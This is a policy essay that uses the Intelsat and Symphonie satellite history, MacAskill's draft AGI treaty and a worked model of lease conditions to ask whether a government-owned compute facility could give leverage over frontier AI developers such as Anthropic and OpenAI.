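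The question of whether Europe could rely on those launches then became a dispute about how to count votes in Intelsat's Assembly. In October 1970 the State Department told the Europeans that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat found against it, which they understood to require a two-thirds vote. COMSAT objected. In January 1971 the under secretary of state, U. Alexis Johnson, assured COMSAT's president in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* that the satellite's supporters would instead have to win two thirds of the Assembly. With all 77 members voting, they would have needed 52 votes instead of 26. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of their getting them if the United States was opposed. His covering note shows that he had used wording supplied by COMSAT's president.

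The letter effectively gave the Intelsat Assembly a veto. Article XIV did not make the Assembly's findings binding, but the United States would not promise a launch without a favourable one. A private company with a stake in the existing network had helped write this condition.

Symphonie's sponsors lost their own rocket when Europa II's European backers cancelled it in April 1973, after it had failed at launch in November 1971. The Soviet Union was willing to launch the satellites but could not do so until 1976. Symphonie's expected cost had already risen from $40 million to almost $130 million by 1970, and the satellites would be of little use to the sponsors until they were launched.

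In June 1974 France and West Germany agreed to NASA's conditions. They confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever became operational. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. The historian Badenoch writes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

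Symphonie is a clear case of a supplier deciding what customers could do with their own product. France and Germany accepted burdensome terms, giving up the commercial use they had wanted for their satellites, because they had almost no alternative left. NASA also had little to lose by refusing, since the American government cared much more about Intelsat than about two launch fees. SpaceX, by contrast, depends on Anthropic's rent.

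Europe got better terms from Intelsat by trying to build an alternative, years before that alternative could have replaced any of Intelsat's services. The CIA's analysts saw signs that Symphonie had helped European companies win more of Intelsat's work. Companies outside the United States got none of the contract for Intelsat's first satellite, 3% and 6% for the next two generations, and between 28% and 37% for the fourth.

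### How Intelsat lost its hold

European governments agreed in July 1973 to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, France wanted the rocket to make Europe independent of the United States. Historians generally think that American launch policy influenced the decision, along with France's nuclear missile programme and its poor relations with Washington. The American conditions on launches gave Europe a good reason to pay for an alternative.

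European telephone administrations had meanwhile set up a regional satellite organisation, Eutelsat, which launched its first satellite in 1983. Ariane also won business from Intelsat. Galaxy 17 was the 38th Intelsat satellite to use an Ariane rocket since 1983, according to a launch kit from Arianespace (2020), which sells the launches.

The American government then gave up on the single system it had designed. American companies applied in 1983 to compete with Intelsat, and President Reagan decided in 1984 to allow it. In July 1985 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, conditionally approved several separate systems. Their operators could sell customised private networks but could not connect them to the public telephone network, which left Intelsat its main business for the time being. Pelton (2025), who worked at COMSAT and Intelsat from 1969 to 1989,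 credits 1980s deregulation with opening the commercial satellite market.

One of the new competitors was PanAmSat, a private American company. Its first satellite was launched in June 1988 on the first Ariane 4, according to another Arianespace launch kit. PanAmSat was competing with Intelsat, using a European rocket, and doing so with Washington's permission, none of which would have been possible in 1974.

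Intelsat also lost business to fibre-optic cables. The first one across the Atlantic opened in 1988, and during the 1990s ordinary telephone calls between fixed points moved from Intelsat to cables. The 1971 agreement made competition more damaging because it required Intelsat to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of use. When competitors forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, Intelsat also had to cut them in poor countries where it had no competitors. Developed countries lost interest in supporting it, and after the Cold War the United States had less need to court developing countries through satellites.

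Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new competitor in 1998 and became a private company in 2001. Governments kept only a supervisory organisation, ITSO. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) makes it responsible for ensuring that the company follows certain core principles of public service. In 2026, ITSO was still working out how to protect the radio frequencies and orbital positions that members regard as a common heritage. Its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) lists bankruptcy and the sale of satellites to a third party among the events that might require ITSO to act.

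Intelsat's network grew between 1974 and the mid-1980s, but the organization lost leverage over its members. By then they could reach orbit without American permission, and the American government no longer wanted to stop them.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat's early years as a model for developing AGI, alongside CERN and the wartime Manhattan Project. They don't claim it is clearly better than either, but they expect AGI to be used mainly for commerce, as communications satellites were, whereas CERN does basic science. They argue that Intelsat shows governments can jointly build such a technology, and that the United States and its allies both did better than if the United States had acted alone. The model could appeal to Washington because Intelsat's weighted voting gave the United States control while allies kept some influence. Intelsat also shows that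 a small group can move quickly, since the United States passed the law creating COMSAT in August 1962 and the interim agreement followed two years later.

The American government also used Intelsat to steer satellite technology. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed more expensive ground stations and suited traffic between rich countries. The government instead got geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

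MacAskill turned the comparison into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop AGI. Half of its data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

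The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the files that contain it), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

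The founders' combined 67% only just exceeds two thirds. Companies could buy equity but would not get votes, so if they bought the whole 23% and votes were proportional to equity, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The only check left would be a requirement that the other founders agree, which the draft treaty text omits. MacAskill evidently intends the American share of votes to stay at 52%, so a final treaty would have to specify that share.

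The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to stay clearly ahead and make companies want to work for it. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and admits that governments might struggle to put that much into one project.

But developers would not be free to compare offers under this plan, because members would ban training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations outside the project unless it approved them. Without that approval, a developer in a member country could legally train only a smaller model. The threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal. Like Belfield's single world facility, the project would get its authority from the ban. It would also rely on control of the chip supply. Members could buy advanced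 chips, and countries that broke the rules would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

### Objections to the comparison

The Intelsat precedent is hard to apply to AI because the American government had a monopoly on rockets among Western countries, while private companies own almost all AI chips. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this, but reply that governments may become more involved as AI needs more energy and money and becomes more important to national security. AT&T's experience gives them some support, since the United States did push aside a private leader. But AT&T had only experimental satellites and a plan, and needed government rockets to carry it out. Today's developers already have working data centers and hundreds of millions of users, which a government would have to take away or restrict.

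Export licences for chips come closest to the old control over rockets, but they give Washington power over foreign buyers, such as Abu Dhabi or a European consortium, but not over a data center in Texas. Other parts of the chip supply chain belong to different countries. MacAskill and Hadshar think this strengthens the case for an international project, because the United States depends on allies for AI in a way it did not for satellites. That dependence would help allies negotiate a better deal, but the two writers admit it might also slow the negotiations, since Intelsat came together quickly partly because Europe was so weak. MacAskill would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan, the most important supplier because TSMC makes the most advanced chips there, would then have less say than New Zealand.

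Intelsat's decline raises a different doubt, about whether a pooled facility's leverage would last. Intelsat had close to a monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, and then lost it. An advocate can answer that a decade, or even less, might be enough. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for a few months at a critical stage could be hugely valuable, and the United States knowingly gave up later influence over Intelsat to control the early choices. This is a good reply if the project exists before the critical stage. Intelsat took two years to get from law to treaty, which was fast for diplomacy, but the largest AI site would grow 11-fold in two years at its historical pace.

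Military secrecy may be harder to handle. Intelsat could be open to many countries because armed forces built separate systems for classified communications. The same AI model might run a call centre or plan a cyberattack, so governments could not easily separate the civilian project from the military one. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest restricting full technical access to a few close allies and offering everyone else limited membership. That would make the project more feasible but give up much of the broad membership that made Intelsat an attractive model.

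A monopoly on AGI could also be dangerous in itself. MacAskill's main worries about an international project include that it might concentrate power more, decide more slowly and innovate less than well-regulated private companies. His safeguards are the kill switches and encrypted model weights, with parts of the weights distributed among the founders so that no country could use the model alone. Intelsat's history is not evidence of whether such safeguards would hold, because no member could have used its satellites to dominate the others. Half of the data centers would be on American soil, where the government could try to disable the switches before anyone used them.

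Finally, the United States might decline. In 1961 it committed to a shared satellite system without real pressure from allies, because sharing served its own purpose in the Cold War. MacAskill suggests it might do so again to share costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. He adds that allies could threaten to withhold lithography machines or supply China instead. He concedes that governments are far from making such threats today, and expects that to change if leaders come to believe that AGI is close. But American leaders who believed that might be just as likely to decide that sharing AGI was too risky.

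## What the cases share, and whether scale alone sets the terms

The seven cases include a budget that nobody funded, a physics laboratory and a satellite network, so only a few questions apply to all of them.

| Case | Size beside the tenant's fleet | Who pays | Who came | Terms beyond price | Did they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European blueprint, 2024 | 1.01 million H100-equivalents, or 58% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | The EU, member countries and some companies, as proposed | Nobody, since nobody built it | None for companies that rent chips | Untested |
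| EU gigafactories | 100,000 for one large project, or 6% of the same fleet | Private consortia; the EU buys computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries at least match it | No sites yet | User screening, prior approval of some foreign customers, European control of operations | Untested |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | 16–20% at first, perhaps half by the end of 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic, a direct competitor | Short notice, and a right to reclaim chips that Musk announced but no public contract shows | SpaceX gave up early notice until 2027 for more rent |
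| Microsoft and OpenAI | Nearly all until 2024, about 60% of spending in late 2026 | Microsoft | OpenAI | Exclusive supply, a licence to the models, a revenue share, a stake | Exclusivity ended, the rest survives in weaker form |
| Stargate UAE | At most 4–5% when the first part opens | G42, which the Emirati national security adviser chairs | OpenAI | None known on models; American rules on users and operators | No known breach |
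| CERN | No rival machine of similar energy | Member states | Physicists | Committee approval, publication, no military work | Yes, since the 1950s |
| Intelsat | Nearly all international satellite traffic of its members | Members, in proportion to use | Telephone companies and ministries | Limits on separate systems | For about two decades |

In these cases, larger suppliers don't consistently impose stricter terms. SpaceX may supply half of Anthropic's compute, but as far as outsiders can tell it has obtained only rent and a short notice period. CERN's yearly budget would buy about 3% of the compute at Colossus 2, yet its users follow rules on access, publication and military work. France and West Germany gave up the most of any customers. They let NASA restrict the commercial use of their own satellites in exchange for two launches, because they had no other way to reach orbit in time.

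None of these owners is known to have obtained conditions on how a frontier developer trains or tests its models by supplying compute alone. Microsoft came closest by limiting which open-weight models OpenAI may publish, but it also held a large stake and a licence. Still, only Microsoft and SpaceX have supplied enough of a developer's compute to try, and neither seems to have asked for many such conditions, so the cases are fairly weak evidence that a determined public owner would fail.

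The argument that a big enough public facility would give governments leverage has five premises:

1. Governments can fund a facility at frontier scale and keep it there.
2. Frontier developers would rent from it.
3. A tenant could not replace the capacity at a tolerable cost.
4. The owner would carry out a threat to withdraw it.
5. Terms tied to one site would change how the tenant builds and releases models everywhere.

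### Paying for scale, and continuing to pay

A group of rich governments could raise the $47 billion or so that a site like Colossus 2 would cost. They would find it harder to keep buying new chips every four or five years and expanding in between. European states have funded CERN for about seventy years, but it costs roughly $1.5 billion a year and its machines last for decades. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion to its gigafactories. Legislatures can also withdraw funding, as the US Congress did when it cancelled a half-built collider in Texas.

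Rent from tenants could fund the site instead of taxes. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a fully rented site the size of Colossus 2 would earn about $26 billion a year and cost about $11 billion to own and run. The remaining $15 billion would buy about 0.4 GW of new capacity a year, a quarter of what the site would need to keep up with the largest private one at the historical rate of growth. Rent would therefore ease doubts about solvency, but an owner that depends on it can't easily evict the tenant who pays it, whereas a tax-funded owner can, as long as its funding is renewed in each budget.

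A site's leverage over a tenant depends on its share of the tenant's computing supply. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, a site like Colossus 2 would supply about 10% of it. Supplying 30% would take 3.6 GW and about $137 billion, and 60% would take 7.2 GW and about $274 billion. No government has proposed spending that much, so the premise that a government would fund the site looks sound at 10% and doubtful for anything larger.

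### Whether developers would rent

Frontier developers would almost certainly rent computing power from a CERN for AI on commercial terms. Anthropic rented from an owner who had spent two years insulting it, Google rents from SpaceX despite having a very large fleet of its own, and OpenAI has kept a site that Iran's armed forces named as a target.

By the time a public site opened, though, developers might have committed their budgets elsewhere. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic's first filing listed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer that has already committed to buying enough computing capacity gains little from another supplier.

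So far, long contracts haven't covered Anthropic's needs. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute on top of them, at a significantly higher price. If demand keeps running ahead of plans, a public site that starts renting out compute late will still find customers. But Kahn also points out that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If they did, Anthropic would be paying for chips it didn't need, and a public site would have nothing to offer it.

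There is little evidence on whether developers would rent under conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. If that reading is right, Anthropic would accept testing much more readily than a delay that applied to it alone.

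### How hard the capacity would be to replace

Anthropic has enough money to replace a landlord, but doing so would take time. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which would build about 3.4 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. Lenders have already agreed to finance more than 1 GW of Google's chips for Anthropic, but Epoch AI expects them to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. So even a buyer with financing and a supplier waits about a year for a gigawatt. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* adds that Anthropic's many signed contracts don't mean that the data centers have power and permits.

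PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a piece of investor research, estimates that an emergency move off Colossus would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. That is a large sum, equal to about two and a half to four months of rent under the original deal, but it is small relative to Anthropic's cash.

Frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rich developer that lost its chips might be able to replace them by outbidding other customers. This would work well for tens of thousands of chips, which cloud companies can reassign within weeks, but much less well for a million, because other customers also have contracts and the chips are scattered among many sites. How easily a tenant could replace its compute therefore depends on how much it would lose at once.

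### Whether the owner would carry out the threat

NASA is the only supplier in these cases that withheld something until the customer gave in, and it had little to lose by waiting. SpaceX would have a lot to lose by doing the same, because it depends on Anthropic's rent.

Unlike SpaceX, a government has other income, but it may depend on the tenant in other ways. Stargate UAE is supposed to connect Emirati government agencies to OpenAI's models, so cutting OpenAI off could interrupt the state's own services. Ministers would also have to defend an empty data center that had cost taxpayers tens of billions.

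The owner can put pressure on a developer without evicting it. By refusing or delaying new chips, the owner loses only future rent, and a developer whose fleet grows three- or fourfold a year would notice quickly. But after a year without new chips, the site's share of that fleet would fall to a third or a quarter of what it had been, so the owner could use this tactic only once or twice before it stopped mattering.

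### Whether terms at one site would spread

This is the weakest premise. A developer with several suppliers can train a model in Texas, release it from there and never bring it to the public site. Symphonie's owners had no such option, because a satellite is launched only once and NASA's conditions applied for the rest of the satellite's life.

The lease could instead bind the whole company, for example by requiring outside tests of every model wherever the company trained it. A developer short of chips might sign. But the owner would have no right to enter the company's other data centers, so it would rely mainly on the developer's own reports to spot breaches. Self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Some copies of a model are also beyond the developer's direct control because cloud companies run them. Epoch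 AI estimates that the compute cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's models through their own services would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

A public site's rules could still affect models run elsewhere if a developer needed the site's capacity for a launch. Developers probably prefer to run the same model at all their suppliers, so if the site refused to run untested models, the developer would have to test the model that everyone else was going to use. This would work only if the site supplied a large part of the developer's inference, and even then the developer could first release the model on a smaller scale elsewhere.

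### A worked example

Suppose a public site supplies a share $s$ of a developer's compute, and the site's owner threatens to withdraw that compute unless the developer accepts a new condition. The developer can replace the capacity in $T$ months, and the lease guarantees $n$ months' notice. How costly a condition would the developer accept?

The inputs are assumptions, scaled to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when Cape Fear Advisors put its revenue at $17.0 billion and its compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion:

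- The whole fleet earns $m$ = $2.4 billion a month more than it costs.
- Replacement chips cost the same rent and all arrive at the end of the $T$ months.
- The owner gives no notice, so $n = 0$.
- Outside testing costs the developer $0.2 billion.
- Holding back the next major model for three months costs $5.4 billion, the amount by which Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from the second quarter to the third. Holding it back for six months costs $16.2 billion, because the developer misses one step of growth in the first quarter and two in the second.

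If every chip is equally valuable, the developer's loss from eviction is

$$L_1 = s\,m\,(T-n)$$

A sensible developer would drop its least valuable work first, though. If the value of its work declines steadily, from the best use down to a last chip that is worth only its rent, the loss is

$$L_2 = s^2\,m\,(T-n)$$

Losing a tenth of the fleet then reduces the surplus by only a hundredth. In both cases the loss is zero if $n$ is at least as long as $T$. The developer accepts a condition when the condition's cost $C$ is less than the loss, which is the leverage inequality for an existing tenant.

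| Share of compute | Replacement time | Loss if all chips are equally valuable | Strictest condition accepted | Loss if the least valuable work goes first | Strictest condition accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | $0.7 billion | Testing | $0.07 billion | None |
| 10% | 18 months | $4.3 billion | Testing | $0.4 billion | Testing |
| 30% | 3 months | $2.2 billion | Testing | $0.6 billion | Testing |
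| 30% | 18 months | $13.0 billion | Three-month delay | $3.9 billion | Testing |
| 60% | 3 months | $4.3 billion | Testing | $2.6 billion | Testing |
| 60% | 18 months | $25.9 billion | Six-month delay | $15.6 billion | Three-month delay |

Governments could get developers to agree to testing in almost every case, because it burdens them little. To get them to agree to delays, governments would need a site that supplies a large share of the developers' compute and would take a long time to replace. If the chips are equally valuable, a site that supplies 60% of a developer's compute and takes three months to replace gives governments the same leverage as one that supplies 10% and takes eighteen months.

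If replacement takes eighteen months, the owner needs 13% of the developer's compute to win a three-month delay under the generous valuation, and 35% under the cautious one. For a company with 12 GW, building those shares would cost about $57 billion and $160 billion.

Three months' notice, the period in SpaceX's lease, would eliminate the owner's leverage in every three-month row, including its ability to insist on testing, but would hardly matter in the eighteen-month rows. To keep some leverage over a tenant with quick alternatives, a public owner would need shorter notice than a commercial landlord gives, which would make the lease less attractive to tenants.

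The example overstates the losses in some ways and understates them in others. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. On those figures, it could lose a third of its chips and still serve all its paying customers by pausing experiments. The revenue loss would come later, when the next model was late. But the example leaves out costs of moving, such as paying two suppliers at once. PitchBook's figure of $3–5 billion for an emergency move is higher than both estimates for a 30% share and a three-month replacement, and SpaceX supplied roughly that share or less in the summer.

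It also treats the threat as a single event. A developer that gave in once would expect more demands and immediately start looking for other suppliers. Before signing, the developer would still have time to arrange capacity elsewhere, so it would accept much less than the table suggests unless chips were scarce.

### Developers that need no landlord

A public owner could take back only the extra chips it had rented to an integrated developer such as Google DeepMind, because the developer's corporate group owns most of the data centers it uses.

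This also makes any condition more damaging to the companies that do rent. If OpenAI had to hold back a model for three months and Google didn't, Google would win some of OpenAI's customers during the delay. OpenAI would then have a good reason to own its computing infrastructure instead of renting it. Anthropic has already started in that direction by leasing chips for dedicated data centers, and strict rental conditions would probably speed this up.

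### Owner and tenant need each other

A very large site has few possible customers. Reflection AI, one of the smaller developers that SpaceX supplies, pays $150 million a month, which would rent about 60,000 H100-equivalents at the price per chip that Anthropic paid in the summer. Filling a site like Colossus 2 would take more than twenty customers of that size, so in practice the owner would need OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud company.

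In the worked example, the developer spends $3.3 billion a month on compute. A landlord that supplies 30% of it would lose about $1 billion for each month the site stood empty after an eviction. Six empty months would cost the landlord $6 billion, more than the developer would lose in four of the six rows even on the generous valuation. For the threat to work, the landlord would have to value the condition at more than that, or at least convince the developer that it did.

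As with SpaceX and Anthropic, a shortage of chips would strengthen the owner's position and a glut would strengthen the tenant's. If a site opens in 2029, its owner's bargaining position will depend on the chip market at that time.

Evicting a large tenant would cost the owner less if the site had two of them. If OpenAI and Anthropic each rented half, either might take over the other's chips. Smaller customers would spread the risk further, which is one practical reason for the EU's requirement that gigafactory operators widen their customer base over time.

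### What a landlord can plausibly obtain

A compute provider knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long, and it can refuse to run a job. Researchers have proposed using these abilities for oversight since at least 2023, when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that American cloud companies verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify theirs. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes later work that gives cloud companies the roles of "securers, record-keepers, verifiers, and enforcers".

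Those roles match conditions that a public landlord could write into a lease:

| Condition | What the owner can do at its own site | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Record the size and timing of each tenant's large jobs | Jobs at other suppliers |
| User screening | Check who rents chips and who resells them | People who reach the models through other services |
| Security standards | Inspect how the tenant stores its models there | Copies stored elsewhere |
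| Testing before use | Refuse to run a model that outside evaluators haven't tested | Models that the tenant trains and releases elsewhere |

A public owner could ask for all four without waiting for new legislation. Private companies often don't have to do any of this. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they know with the government. CNAS thought that providers probably collect some of this information anyway, at least about very large customers, but that informal knowledge falls well short of a proper reporting system.

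A public site would give regulators a complete record of its own compute use, but no records from other providers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could report how much compute each developer uses, which would let regulators identify developers training models above a set size, and could refuse to serve unlicensed firms. Regulators would need reports from every provider, because a developer can split its training runs and experiments among several.

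Inference is harder to oversee than training. A training run is a long job for one identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of a large number of small requests, many generated automatically by other programs, as *Beyond Training* explains. Screening the company that rents the chips reveals little about who is behind those requests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies instead look for unusually large inference jobs and report any that use more compute than the model's training did, unless a trusted party is running them. An organization that rents out chips could do this on its own hardware, but it would miss a user who split the work across three providers, and it could do nothing about open-weight models running on private machines.

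So a landlord can plausibly get reporting, screening, security and testing for the work done on its own site. It can't decide what a tenant trains in another company's data center, when the tenant releases it or whether the tenant publishes the weights. Most advocates of a CERN for AI want to influence those decisions, but a lease covers them only if the tenant has agreed to company-wide terms that someone can check.

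### Scale joined to something else

An exclusivity agreement would directly prevent a developer from getting compute elsewhere. But Microsoft couldn't keep its exclusivity once OpenAI needed more compute than one supplier could provide, and a public owner with a fixed budget would probably lose it sooner. Intelsat kept its position longer because the American government also controlled the rockets that launched satellites.

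A licensing law is stronger than either because it applies to companies that own their data centers as well as to tenants. Belfield describes four kinds of duties such a law could impose: notifying the government before a very large training run, describing security arrangements, reporting large data centers and foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. A landlord could require most of these at its own site, but the law would also cover Google's data centers.

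The law would also make conditions easier to accept, because a developer that delayed wouldn't lose business to rivals if they had to wait as well. That fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic as refusing to slow down alone but accepting the idea of slowing down together. A public site would add to such a law, since private providers may cooperate grudgingly with regulators and the government's own site wouldn't. It could also give officials practical knowledge of how large training runs work, and let smaller developers meet the rules without building their own security systems.

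Controlling chips gives a government much wider reach than owning a site. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on data centers that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by using the chips remotely.

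The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers, and that operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

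An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold is only about 760 H100-equivalents. In the worked example, on the cautious valuation, a landlord had to provide about 17% of a tenant's whole fleet just to obtain testing if the tenant could replace the chips in three months. The American government can set terms for a cluster of fewer than a thousand chips in another country because it controls their supply.

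The rule also shows how a government can regulate remote access without a new law. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips. At the time, BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. The November rule regulates the service through the chips, which do count as exports. It concerns Chinese customers and doesn't cover how OpenAI or Anthropic train their models, so it is an example of the method, not a safety rule for frontier developers.

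Few governments could use this method. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief, and the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have far more influence over that supply than a group of chip buyers would.

Some doubt that compute is a good way to govern American developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that monitoring built into chips would amount to a government-mandated security hole and might push users into an underground market. It also calls limits on compute for the domestic economy senseless. The first objection is serious for monitoring inside chips, but a lease can require testing and records of large jobs without it. The second is mainly about losing AI's economic benefits, and it applies to a public site only if the site displaces private ones.

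A competitive public laboratory would help in a different way, by giving the owner its own use for the chips. SpaceX had no better use for Colossus 1, so it had a strong reason to keep a paying tenant there. A public laboratory that could use the chips immediately would lose rent by evicting a tenant but gain valuable computing capacity for its own research, so the tenant would take the threat of eviction more seriously.

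The laboratory would have to be good enough to use the chips well, and it would compete with its tenants for them. If the facility in the European blueprint rented half of its chips to Anthropic, its own researchers would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what OpenAI probably uses. Once a project went well, the researchers would want the rented chips back, and Anthropic would ask for a guarantee that it could keep them.
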